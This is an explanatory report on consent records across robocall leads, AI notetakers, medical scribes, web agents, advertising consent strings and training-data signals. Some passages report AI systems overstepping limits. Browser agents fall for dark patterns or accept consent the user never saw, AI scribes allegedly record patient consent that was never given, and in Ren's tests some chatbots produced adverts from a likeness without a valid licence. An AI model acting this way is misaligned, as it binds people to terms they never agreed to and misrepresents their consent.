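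That is a good line, but the comparison is weak. Someone waiting for a parcel expects to hear about it, and the exemptions for banks and clinics cover only numbers that the customer supplied. A voter may never have dealt with the caller. The constitutional argument could also backfire. The political consultants' association challenged the same ban hoping to end it, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down only an exception for calls collecting government debts, because it favoured speech on one subject. An exemption for political calls would also favour one subject.

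Opponents think the conditions would protect very little. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) argues in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that a limit on each caller means nothing when so many committees, campaigns and non-profits could call. Forty groups that each kept to the limit could call one phone 120 times in a month. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, so a request made in the last week of a campaign would come too late. EPIC adds that nobody has a workable definition of a political call. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "chaos and deception so close to Election Day".

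In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent recorded calls that falsely warned voters in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The FCC fined them $5.1 million under the TCPA for calling without consent, so it did not have to prove that the message was a lie. Critics often cite the AI imitation of President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters in January 2024 to skip the primary, but that call is poor evidence about consent because the FCC fined the consultant behind it for faking the caller ID.

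The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index, and EPIC was still urging the FCC to reject it on 30 October, four days before the midterms. The FCC's September notice, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), does not limit the exemption to one election. If the FCC grants the petition, political callers will not need consent for these calls, so they will have no reason to launder it.

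### Everyone else in the meeting

Maria joins a video call with a supplier, and the supplier's sales manager uses an AI notetaker. The notetaker's vendor has a contract with the manager but has never dealt with Maria. Vendors handle this through terms that make the account holder responsible for getting any permission the law requires from the other people on the call.

Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter.ai account, sued Otter in federal court in August 2025. He alleges that its notetaker joined and recorded a Zoom call he was on, and that the company used such conversations to train its transcription software. He says Otter at most asks the meeting's host for permission and leaves account holders to get it from everyone else. Several similar suits have joined his. The claims were still allegations in August 2026, when Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker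 Suits* used them to advise companies to treat notetakers as devices for capturing communications.

The clause determines whether the vendor or the manager broke a promise, and perhaps who pays. It cannot supply Maria's agreement, because she is not a party to it and the vendor usually doesn't know whether the manager asked her.

Whether her agreement matters depends on which law applies. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, so the manager's own consent may be enough. One party's consent is not enough, however, if the recording is made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and plaintiffs argue that breaking state privacy law qualifies. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

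A suit against Granola is a harder test of the arrangement because Granola's notetaker does not appear in the meeting. It takes the sound from the user's own microphone and speakers. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports the allegation that Granola advertises this invisibility. The product can post a notice in the meeting chat or put a watermark on the video, but only if the customer turns these on. On some plans, Granola allegedly also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Maria cannot change any of these settings because she has no account.

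Training also affects whether a vendor counts as an eavesdropper. A vendor can argue that it is only the manager's tool, like a tape recorder. That argument is sensible if the vendor transcribes the call and hands over the text, but much weaker if it keeps the conversation for its own use. Some California judges treat a vendor as an outsider if it is able to do this, whether or not it does.

### Consent that the software wrote down

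AI medical scribes raise a stranger problem, because the software that needs consent can also write the record that consent was given. A scribe records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign.

Jose Saucedo had a routine examination at Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, in July 2025. When he read the notes afterwards, he found that the visit had been recorded with software from Abridge. He also found a statement in the notes that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. Saucedo filed a class action that November, alleging that neither thing happened. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. As with Otter, no trial has tested the allegations.

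If Saucedo is right, this is invented consent, like the leads that Response Tree sold from websites that did not exist. It may be more dangerous, because courts and insurers treat medical notes as reliable. Nobody need have lied. A standard sentence in a template and a doctor signing the twentieth note of the day would be enough. Sharp's best answer would be a doctor who remembers asking, or a recording on which the question can be heard. The complaint says the vendor kept audio for about 30 days, so most of that evidence would be gone before a patient thought to look. Patients may also struggle to get hold of it, as in the dispute over a telehealth visit described in Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*

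Other suits have followed. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reports a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, which requires consent from everyone in the conversation. Ohio law requires only one party's consent, so the suit against Dayton Children's Hospital probably depends more on what happened to the recordings. Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports the claim that Abridge could take the recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. The patients there are children, so even proper consent would come from a parent rather than the patient.

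These are only a few lawsuits, and complaints contain only the plaintiffs' side. But Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) also cites a Medscape investigation that found widespread failures to get patients' consent. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes the same worry among therapists and their patients, who have more to lose from a recording than people seen for minor physical problems.

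### When an AI agent presses the button

Suppose Maria never sees the quote form. She tells an AI agent, software that operates websites on a user's behalf, to find her three car insurance quotes. The agent fills in her details and submits the form, whose small print permits recorded calls from thousands of companies.

Under ordinary agency law, a person is bound by what her agent does with actual authority, which covers what she told the agent to do and whatever is reasonably incidental to it. She is also bound if her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had authority, or if she later approves the act knowing the important facts. Software cannot be an agent in this sense. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a program as its user's tool. Electronic contract statutes reach a similar result. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions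 Act, which nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds.

Under those rules, Maria has asked for quotes and is probably bound by the site's ordinary terms. Her consent to robocalls is much more doubtful, because calls from debt firms are not incidental to finding car insurance. E-SIGN also defines an electronic signature as something a person adopts with the intent to sign, and Maria did not know there was anything to sign.

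The website's operator can fairly reply that it could not see her instructions. She chose the software and sent it to the form, and a customer who sends an assistant to fill in paperwork cannot later disown the parts she dislikes. The operator can also point out that the law normally treats people as knowing what their agents learn on the job. Software can read a list of 8,663 partners in seconds, so if courts applied that principle to it, Maria would lose her best argument, that nobody could have read the list.

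The reply works better for contracts than for consent. Contract law protects the other side's reasonable reliance, but the Eleventh Circuit asks whether the recipient of a call "clearly and unmistakably" agreed to it. A click she neither made nor heard about is weak evidence of that. The GDPR is stricter still, since it requires an informed indication of the person's own wishes.

Experiments suggest the problem will not be rare. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), Ersoy and colleagues built shopping, streaming and news sites with manipulative design features they could switch on and off. When one feature was on, agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang tried 700 tasks and found that manipulative designs steered agents to the wrong result in more than 70% of them, compared with 31% for people. Larger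 models and models that reasoned longer did worse. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), Ukani and colleagues tested eight browser agents and found that some entered sensitive personal details into form fields unprompted.

All three studies tested agents from 2025, and today's are much more capable. None counted how often an agent agreed to marketing calls, so they are only indirect evidence about quote forms. Still, the consent farms described earlier depend on this kind of design, and an agent told to finish a task has a reason to press the green button.

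A user can reduce the risk by telling the agent to refuse all marketing consent and to stop if a site requires it. The developer can do more by making the agent pause and show the user the wording before it accepts anything beyond the task.

### Notices, announcements and the trouble of asking

Deployers have a reasonable general defence. People have heard "this call may be recorded" for decades and stay on the line. A visible notetaker appears in the participant list. Stopping a forty-person webinar to collect signatures is impractical, and most participants would be glad of the notes. California's law also dates from 1967, when lawmakers were thinking about hidden microphones and tapped phone lines.

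The defence is strongest when the notetaker is visible. Someone who sees it in the meeting, knows what it is and carries on talking has a weak complaint about the notes. Some people do object, and PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun to eject notetakers from meetings. But staying silent would not have been consent to training, and people can't eject a notetaker they can't see. Granola can point to its optional notices, but they are off by default, which is hard to defend in a product sold on the promise that others won't know.

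Whether a recorded announcement secures consent depends on its wording. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". A voice agent made by SoundHound answered, transcribed her words and took her name and card number. According to her complaint, SoundHound kept the data to improve its own models. As Bleicher and Landis explain, she argues that the announcement did not mention an outside AI company or that the company would use the call for its own purposes. The TCPA does not help her, because she made the call. The deployer cannot rely on impracticality, since an announcement was already playing and one more sentence could have disclosed SoundHound's role and the training.

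The defence hardly works in a clinic, where the doctor is sitting opposite one patient and can ask in ten seconds. Federal health privacy law does let a hospital share records with contractors for treatment without a separate authorisation, but it does not displace a state law against recording people without their consent. The defence is no stronger for the debt firm, which can have a person make the call if it cannot get consent for an AI voice.

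A deployer can sometimes get a complaint dismissed without showing consent. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had switched on AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. The judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the users had not identified any personal information that the AI had actually accessed, or shown concrete harm. The judge did not address whether they had agreed to the features. The users have since amended their complaint.

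### Who asked, in what words, and where the answer is

A reviewer should first find out who or what asked the person for consent to the AI system's use on them. The answer has to be a named person or a particular screen. "Our customers must obtain all necessary consents" describes a duty but doesn't show whether anyone performed it. If the person's own AI agent clicked the consent button, nobody asked the person unless the agent showed them the wording.

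The next thing to check is the wording of the consent request, which should say that an AI system is involved, which company receives the data and whether that company keeps it for training. Agreeing to "May I record this?" does not cover using the recording to train the vendor's next model. Likewise, consent to an "artificial voice" on an old form requesting a price quote is weak evidence that the person agreed to negotiate with an AI system.

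The last thing to establish is where the person's answer is recorded and who recorded it. A timestamped chat message, a doctor's own entry or the agent's log of the page it accepted is useful evidence, but a sentence repeated word for word in every patient's notes is worth very little. The reviewer can check this in an afternoon by picking five appointments or meetings from the past week and asking the people who were there whether anyone asked for their consent.

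## How consent can be recorded so that it travels with the data

If the debt firm asks the aggregator to prove that Maria agreed, the aggregator can send only what somebody recorded at the time and passed along. Lead sellers, advertising companies and AI developers have each built systems for keeping and sharing such records. Most of these systems record the click well but store almost nothing about what happened to the permission afterwards.

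### A full record of one insurance quote

The GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, but prescribes no format. According to Cookie Gate's *Consent Record*, the UK regulator advises companies to keep a dated document or timestamp, or a note of the time and date if the person consented aloud. That may be enough for the company that asked for consent, but a company three steps down the chain has never seen the form, so it also needs a record of the wording, the recipients, the purposes, an expiry date, each handover and the consent's current status.

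Suppose the comparison site Maria used had let her choose among three named car insurers. A full record of her lead could then look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | Usually omitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Maria, mobile ending 0142, confirmed by a code texted to that phone | The confirmation is |
| Page and wording | Copy of the form as she saw it, with the consent text and the label on the button | No, if there is a certificate |
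| What she did | Ticked the boxes for insurers A and B, left C empty | Sometimes |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 7.42 pm Eastern | No |
| Named recipients | Insurers A and B, under their legal names | Yes |
| Data and purpose | Name, number and car, for car insurance quotes by phone | Yes, except as part of the wording |
| Expiry | 1 June 2026 | Yes |
| Handovers | Site to aggregator, 7.43 pm; aggregator to A, 7.44 pm; aggregator to B, 7.51 pm | Yes |
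| Current status | Withdrawn for A on 9 March; still valid for B | Yes |

This record gives the debt firm no consent to rely on, because it does not name the firm as a recipient, give debt consolidation as the purpose or show a handover to the firm. A buyer's software could check all three before dialling.

Sellers have commercial reasons to omit these fields. A three-month expiry date would end most of the trade in aged leads, and a handover log would show buyers where an aggregator gets its leads, so they could buy there directly. Full records also raise a reasonable privacy concern, because a list of everyone who has held Maria's number is itself sensitive, and copying it to each buyer would spread her details further. Companies can address most of this concern by passing on a reference to the record and letting each company see only the fields it needs.

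### Certificates for phone leads

Consent certificates cover the top half of that table well. The two main services are TrustedForm, from the Texas company ActiveProspect, and Jornaya, whose token is called the LeadiD. Vekaria notes that many quote sites use such services.

Akhtar's *TrustedForm Certify* describes a script that a site's owner adds to a form. When Maria opens the page, the script copies what the page displays and logs her clicks, scrolling and typing, along with her IP address, browser and the time. ActiveProspect's servers return a web address unique to that visit, which the script puts in a hidden field on the form. When she submits the form, the buyer receives the address with her name and number. The buyer can open it to watch a replay, which the service rebuilds from the stored page and the log of events.

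The buyer then has to claim the certificate. According to Akhtar's *Certificates*, the service creates scrambled "fingerprints" of the phone number and email address the visitor typed, and compares them with the lead the buyer submits. A mismatch means the certificate comes from somebody else's visit. An unclaimed certificate is available for about 72 hours, or for up to 90 days if the script detected a submission. A claimed one commonly lasts up to five years, which is longer than the four years people have to sue under the TCPA.

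ActiveProspect deletes certificates that no customer pays to claim. Its marketing page lists more than 2.5 billion leads certified and 576 million certificates stored each year, so the proof survives for fewer than a quarter of the leads. Some of the rest were probably never sold or called. But if a buyer calls Maria without claiming her certificate, and she complains four months later, neither of them can find out what the form page looked like. She gets no copy of her own, and although anyone with the web address can view a certificate for the first three days, the address is in a field she cannot see.

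Jornaya's service is built to screen leads in bulk. The seller passes the LeadiD to a prospective buyer, who sends it to the service and gets answers at once. Verisk's *TCPA Guardian Enhancements* (2024), a guide from Jornaya's owner at the time, lists these answers, which include whether the consent text matched a version the buyer had approved, the size and contrast of the type, and whether the visitor ticked a box or left it as it was. Each buyer sets its own rules. One might reject any lead that fails a test, while another might accept some failures and email those people instead of calling them.

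Verisk added a company-name test for the FCC's one-to-one rule. The seller labels each name on the form and the box beside it, and the service reports whether the buyer's name appeared and whether the visitor ticked its box. The service can also search the page for words such as "auto insurance" as a rough check that the page was about the buyer's product. The Eleventh Circuit vacated the rule, but the test is still the closest either service has come to recording named recipients. It works only where the seller offers separate boxes and the name matches the buyer's exactly, so it would find no match on a form that refers only to "marketing partners".

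The seller makes several choices that affect the evidence. The website controls when TrustedForm starts and stops recording. A form spread over several web pages produces several certificates, so a buyer who receives one may have a record of only the last page. The snapshot shows the form page but not a partner list behind a link. ActiveProspect also lets account holders pass on "masked" certificates, which hide the source website and the replay so that buyers cannot bypass the account holder. A buyer with a masked certificate can check that the service detected consent wording but cannot see Maria's screen.

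Neither service records an expiry date, later resales or a withdrawal. No law requires a certificate either, though many buyers refuse leads without one.

The two services now have the same owner. ActiveProspect (2026) reports that in December 2025 it completed its purchase of Verisk Marketing Solutions, which included Jornaya. It has renamed the business InfutorData, which sells identity and enrichment data about consumers. ActiveProspect has long promised to use data from the TrustedForm script only for TrustedForm. That promise matters more now that ActiveProspect both acts as an independent witness to people's consent and sells information about them.

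### The advertising industry's consent string

News sites in Europe usually show visitors a banner asking them to accept tracking. Many of these banners use the Transparency and Consent Framework, run by IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising. Unlike lead certificates, the framework's consent string carries a separate answer for each company and purpose.

The framework starts from a register of advertising companies, or vendors, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Global Vendor List*. IAB Europe publishes a new version every Thursday, and in October 2026 it held 953 vendors and 11 standard purposes, such as building an advertising profile. Each vendor declares whether it relies on consent or legitimate interest for each purpose, and how many days it keeps the data. The software that runs the banner, called a consent management platform, displays those declarations and encodes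 the visitor's choices as a string of letters and numbers. The platform usually stores this string in the browser, and the string goes out with requests for adverts.

Peczenyj's *GDPR::IAB::TCFv2* (2023), the manual for a program that decodes consent strings, lists their contents, including a yes or no for each purpose and vendor, the dates the string was created and last updated, the platform and its version, the screen on which the visitor chose, the language, and the version of the vendor list.

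That last number fixes the list of companies the permission can cover. A vendor must judge its permission by the list version in the string it receives, and must check any partner against the same version before passing data on. A company that joined the list a week later was never shown to the visitor, so it gets no data. If lead sellers worked this way, nobody could add a debt firm to "marketing partners" after Maria pressed the button.

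Until this year, a zero in the string beside a vendor relying on legitimate interest could mean either that the visitor had objected to the vendor or that the banner had never shown it. IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025) describes the fix, a mandatory section of the string that lists the vendors shown. New strings without this section have been invalid since 1 March 2026. Older strings remain valid until the visitor renews or changes their choices, because some platforms had kept no record of which vendors they had shown.

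The string's record of consent is still incomplete. It identifies the wording the visitor saw only indirectly, through the platform's version and screen number. According to Consently's *The TC String Explained*, it records dates only to the day, which is too coarse to show whether data left before or after a click on the same day. If the visitor changes her mind, the site writes a new string, but vendors' existing copies don't change. The 11 purposes do not include training AI. The nearest is "develop and improve services", which a vendor might be tempted to stretch to cover it.

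In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that the string is personal data if someone can by reasonable means link it to an identifier, such as the device's IP address, that allows the person to be identified. This applies even if IAB Europe cannot make that link without outside help. The court also held that a trade body such as IAB Europe, which had argued that it merely wrote a standard, can be a joint controller, sharing legal responsibility, if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps determine why and how it happens. That responsibility does not extend automatically to what websites and vendors later do with people's preferences.

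The case went back to the Market Court in Brussels, which ruled on 14 May 2025. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court annulled the authority's 2022 decision for procedural reasons but endorsed its reasoning and confirmed the €250,000 fine. The court found IAB Europe jointly responsible for users' preferences within the framework, but rejected the authority's view that this responsibility extended to the advertising auctions.

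Both sides claimed victory. IAB Europe (2025) stressed the annulment and its own "limited role". The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, deny in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court annulled the decision. They count three annulled points, two of them procedural defects that the court corrected itself. Whether the ruling counts as an annulment matters little in practice, since the infringements and the fine stand.

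Under the rulings, a company that receives strings needs a lawful basis to store them, because the proof of consent is itself regulated data. Whether a "yes" in the string is valid consent still depends on the banner. The framework's rules require participating companies to follow the string, and a vendor outside the framework cannot use it as permission.

### Receipts and signals in the person's own hands

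So far Maria has held none of the evidence. A consent receipt, which is a copy of the consent record for the person who agreed, would give her some. The idea came from the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity. In 2023 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC TS 27560, which sets out what the organisation's record and the person's receipt should contain. Its structure has fields for the notice shown, the purposes, the kinds of data, the recipients, how long the organisation keeps the data and how to withdraw. It also logs events, so a withdrawal is added to the same record.

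This specification comes closer to the sample record than any system that quote sites use commercially. Its weakness is that each organisation writes its own record. An aggregator that resold Maria's lead would have to create another record and link it to the first, and would have little reason to. The specification is voluntary, and neither the TCPA nor the GDPR obliges a company to issue a receipt, so a reviewer can't expect to find one.

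An opt-out signal is a simpler tool that can record a refusal but not what someone accepted. Global Privacy Control, for example, is a browser setting that sends each website a request not to sell or share the visitor's data. The person sets it once, and businesses covered by California's privacy law must obey it. TrustList's *California fines Hertz $1.55m and orders quarterly tests of its tags* reports a case about such signals in which the state's privacy agency also ordered the clothing company Filson to stop sharing device data with advertising firms and pay $217,987. A fine of that size gives companies a reason to read the signal.

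The EU may not adopt a similar measure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that websites be required to honour automated, machine-readable consent choices. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* that EU governments deleted this requirement from the position they agreed in October 2026. The European Parliament has not yet settled its own version, so the requirement could return. Without it, Europeans who refuse tracking in their browser settings will still have to answer consent banners.

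### Signals and labels for training data

For AI training, almost every available signal comes from the website, the publisher or the dataset supplier. Maria sets none of them for the posts she wrote on someone else's site.

| System | Who sets it | Must an AI developer obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset provenance standards | The dataset's supplier | No, unless a contract requires it |
| robots.txt | The website | Not by itself, but EU law gives it weight |
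| AI preferences | The website or publisher | The standard will not enforce itself |
| Really Simple Licensing | The website or publisher | If the developer accepts the licence, or where the law recognises the opt-out |
| Content credentials | Whoever makes, edits or publishes the file | No general duty to follow its training label |

A dataset provenance standard defines a label for a whole collection of data. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Walmart, published one in 2024, and the standards body OASIS has since taken up the work. Its fields cover the source, the dates, the method of collection, the licence and the intended use. One field gives the location of the consent documents, which is useful because a buyer can then read them. *Datasheets for Datasets*, an earlier proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, asks a dataset's creators whether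 the people in it consented, what wording they agreed to, and whether they can withdraw.

Both are voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Developers must disclose whether the data includes personal information, but not whether anyone consented.

The oldest signal is robots.txt, a text file at the top of a website that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, devised it in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal specification in 2022. A site can refuse an AI company's crawler by name while admitting a search engine's. But the file covers only the site it is on. If someone copies Maria's photograph to a second site, the first site's refusal doesn't apply there, and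 it has no effect on copies a crawler has already taken.

Under the IETF's text, robots.txt rules are not a form of access authorisation, and American law largely treats them the same way. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York held, in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI, that robots.txt does not "effectively control" access under the DMCA, and compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Google's SearchGuard differs from the file because it actually stops visitors.

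European law gives robots.txt more force, because the EU copyright directive expects copyright owners who opt out of its general text and data mining exception to do so in machine-readable form for online material. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying these opt-outs. Developers that signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to follow robots.txt. Meta declined to sign. The right to opt out belongs to the copyright owner, but a photographer who posts on a large platform depends on the platform to write the file.

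Robots.txt covers which pages crawlers may fetch, but it has no terms for how the copies may be used. A site that wants to allow copying for search but refuse it for training currently has to guess which crawler does which. An IETF working group on AI preferences, set up in 2025, is meant to define common terms for these choices and ways to attach them to a page or to robots.txt. Enforcement is outside its remit. The group missed its first deadline, August 2025, so sites that adopted early drafts may have to rewrite their files, and anyone reading a signal should note which version it follows.

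Really Simple Licensing lets a website set licence terms, including a price, by adding a line to robots.txt that points to a file. The terms can allow free use, require credit, or charge for each crawl or each time a model uses the content in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and the publisher People Inc. were among the first backers, but when the standard launched in September 2025, no leading AI developer had agreed to follow it. Version 1.0 came out in December 2025 with the support of more than 1,500 organisations. The file alone does not create a contract with a developer who ignores it, but network companies such as Cloudflare can block crawlers that have no licence. For Maria's posts, Reddit would write the terms and collect any fee.

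Content credentials are a signed history that travels with an image or recording, showing what made it and how it was edited. The C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, publishes the specification. A related set of labels can mark a file as allowed, not allowed or restricted for AI training. A copied photograph keeps this information as long as each site along the way preserves it, but many sites strip such data on upload. The signature comes from a camera, program or publisher, so the person in the picture may not know about it.

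### Why origin is not permission

The gap between a file's history and a person's agreement is the subject of a controlled experiment, Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*. Ren, of Singapore Management University, proposes five controls for anyone who uses a real person's face or voice under licence:

- Scope: check each use against the purpose, channel, duration and form that the person permitted.
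- Provenance: trace the file to a recorded origin.
- Attribution: pass on the fact that AI made the content and whose rights it involves.
- Settlement: log each use and match it to the agreed payment.
- Revocation: let the person narrow or withdraw permission, and block later requests.

Ren tested five AI systems (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi) on scope, provenance and revocation. Every image showed Ren's own face, either in a photograph or in a likeness that ChatGPT had generated from it. A fictional company asked to use the image in a conference programme or a paid skincare advert. Each request came with a short licence record, much like the lower half of Maria's table, that gave a status, a permitted purpose, start and end dates, and whether the person had withdrawn consent.

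When told that a use needs valid permission for its stated purpose, the systems in the main test allowed all 60 properly licensed requests and none of the 300 others, which included 60 with a licence for the wrong purpose and 60 with a withdrawn licence. Across a wider set of tests, the systems made no wrong approvals in 540 attempts. A plain structured record therefore works well for deciding which uses to allow, at least when the record is accurate and the rule is explicit.

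Without the rule, the systems wrote the advertising material in 12 of 75 attempts that lacked valid permission. ChatGPT accounted for nine of these and added a warning about the licence each time, but a warning attached to a finished advert does little for the person in it. No system wrote the material when the person had refused or withdrawn permission.

The second experiment added a provenance record to some requests. The record should not change the decision, because where a picture came from has no bearing on whether its subject agreed. When no licence existed, the systems approved none of 29 requests without a provenance record, 5 of 30 with one, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as the file's copyright holder.

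All 13 wrong approvals involved the generated likeness. The systems treated an AI-generated picture as showing no real person and therefore needing nobody's permission, although the face was recognisably Ren's. Nine of those 13 answers also listed the request as not authorised. An explicit refusal stopped every request, whatever the provenance record contained.

The evidence comes from one face, one generated picture and three attempts at each combination, and the records were text in a prompt, with no signed credentials to verify. It shows that the error happens but gives little idea how often. Ren also reports that, with no rule, systems wrote the advert in 16 of 30 unlicensed attempts with a provenance record and in 4 of 15 without one. But the second figure covers only the camera photograph, for which the comparable figure with a record is 6 of 15, and that difference is too small to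 mean much.

The practical lesson holds despite those doubts, because it partly concerns how policies are worded. A likeness policy should state that it covers any recognisable person, including in AI-generated and edited pictures, and reviewers should ask whose face an image shows before asking how someone made it.

### Choosing a system

A company buying a phone lead should insist on a certificate and claim it the day the lead arrives, since an unclaimed certificate may be unavailable after 72 hours. TrustedForm's replay is better evidence in a dispute, while Jornaya's instant results suit a company screening thousands of leads, especially from forms with a separate box for each insurer. A masked certificate is acceptable only if the seller has agreed in writing to unmask it when someone complains. The buyer must also save the partner list from the day the lead arrived, and record the consent's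 expiry date and any withdrawal in its own calling software so that the software can block calls.

A company that gets app data in Europe should ask its supplier for the consent string that came with each record and decode it. The string must show consent for the company's own vendor number and for the intended purpose, and newer strings must also list that number among the vendors shown to the user. Precise location needs a separate opt-in within the framework. The company should also keep a screenshot of the consent banner, because the string does not contain its wording. For data collected through a location prompt on an American phone, the company should keep copies of the prompt and explanatory screens from each version of the app, record which version each batch of data came from, and pass on opt-outs with the data.

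The developer of a training set needs to document the collection under a dataset provenance standard, with one entry per source. It should also save the robots.txt file and any licence terms exactly as they stood at download, because they show what the website permitted. For faces, voices and medical recordings, each person needs a licence record with a purpose, dates and a withdrawal field, like the ones Ren used. If a supplier can fill in the licence field but not the consent documents field, the developer may have a sound copyright licence but should not tell anyone that the people in the data agreed.

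## How to check a consent record, and what it cannot prove

Suppose insurer A, one of the companies whose box Maria ticked, buys a million leads a year from twenty suppliers. Every lead should arrive with a certificate, but nobody at the insurer has ever opened one. Opening them all would take years, but checking a few hundred well-chosen records would show how bad the rest could be.

### How many records to open

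A buyer who opens 300 random records and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If 1% of the leads lacked consent, the chance of drawing 300 good records in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. When a sample has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of records gives the approximate upper limit, which is 10% for 30 records and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

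A failure rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 calls in a million to people who never agreed, or about $5 million at the TCPA's $500 per violation. The 1% ceiling also covers only the failures a reviewer can see. If the reviewer would spot only half of the bad records, finding none in a sample of 300 supports a ceiling of 2%.

The insurer should sample each supplier separately. Suppose all twenty suppliers sell the same number of leads, and nineteen send perfect ones while 40% of the last supplier's are bad. The overall failure rate is only 2%, so a pooled sample of 300 would contain about six bad records, and a manager who sees a 98% pass rate may well approve it. Sampling thirty records from each supplier would find about twelve failures from the bad supplier and none from the others. A supplier with thirty clean records could still have a 10% failure rate, so the insurer should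 check 300 records from each of the largest suppliers and any new ones.

Suppliers' own pass rates are a poor substitute for checking records across the whole chain, because losses add up. One company may drop the consent wording, another may fail to pass on an opt-out, and a third may merge two people's files. If four companies in a row each truthfully report keeping 95% of consents intact, only about 81% are intact at the end (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The total would be higher if the same records failed every time, but a buyer has no reason to expect that.

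### What to do with each record

The buyer should draw the sample itself, from leads it has already called, because a supplier could choose only good records. A lead without a certificate counts as a failure, and the reviewer should not replace it with another lead.

1. Open the stored page and watch the replay. If the certificate is masked, ask the seller to unmask it.
2. Compare the consent wording with the text the supplier promised, and find the buyer's name in the partner list as it stood that day.
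3. Compare the time of the visit with the time of the sale and of the first call. Check the visitor's internet address, ZIP code and email address against the lead.
4. Contact some of the people.
5. Check the number against the buyer's own opt-out list, the National Do Not Call Registry and the Reassigned Numbers Database.

Two lead buyers got into trouble over the second step. Wallet Buddha, which had bought a lead from the site LendYou, told a California court that its name was on the site's partner page. TCPAWorld's *Cost of Cutting Corners* (2026) reports that the judge refused to send the case to arbitration because the company had no admissible evidence of what the form looked like when the plaintiff supposedly visited. In a class action against QuoteWizard, the plaintiff did not dispute that virtually everyone in the class might have clicked a consent form. National Law Review's *LEAD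 GEN MELTDOWN* quotes him arguing that none of the forms mentioned QuoteWizard. An auditor who checked only whether the visits were genuine would have missed both problems.

The fourth step is the most informative, and the one buyers have most reason to dread. An employee should dial by hand, sell nothing, and ask whether the person requested car insurance quotes on a named site that month. The employee should record "yes", "no" and "I don't remember" separately, because, as TCPAWorld's *SERIOUS STUFF* (2026) fairly points out, some people call a valid record fraudulent only because they have forgotten the form. If only 100 of the 300 people reply and none denies the visit, the ceiling rises to 3%, and the people who never answer may include those whose details were stolen.

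Contacting people can also reveal that a phone number belongs to someone other than the person who consented, which no certificate can show. Backman and Taub (2026), in *TCPA Defense Update*, report that a man called Brian made up a phone number on a LendingTree form. The number belonged to a stranger, who received four texts addressed to Brian and sued. The form and Brian's agreement were genuine, but he had agreed to contact on a phone that wasn't his. The company discovered this by finding Brian and asking him.

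### How bad records show themselves

| Failure | What a reviewer sees | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A bot filled in the form | A visit lasting seconds, with no scrolling or corrections | The browser filled in saved details |
| Somebody used a real person's details | A distant internet address, a wrong ZIP code or email, a denial | A mobile network or a privacy tool hid the location |
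| The visitor invented the number | A different name on the voicemail greeting | A shared or reassigned phone |
| The seller changed the wording later | The stored page differs from the copy the seller sends | The seller sent its current form by mistake |
| One record covers many people | The same certificate number or internet address beside different names | A household or a public library |
| The certificate is missing | A dead link or an empty field | The buyer failed to claim it in time |

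An oddity in a consent record can have an innocent cause, and a reviewer who treats every one as fraud will reject too many suppliers. Two or three oddities together are much harder to explain innocently. TCPAWorld's *Lead Fraud on Display* (2024) describes a case in which a plaintiff named Davis pointed to an event log that recorded a three-second visit and to a ZIP code that was not his. The site had advertised job offers, but the calls were about insurance.

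The chief executive of ActiveProspect, which makes TrustedForm, warns in the company's *The recAP* about bots that submit real consumers' data. The TrustedForm certificate's phone-number check does not catch this fraud, because the bot enters the person's real number.

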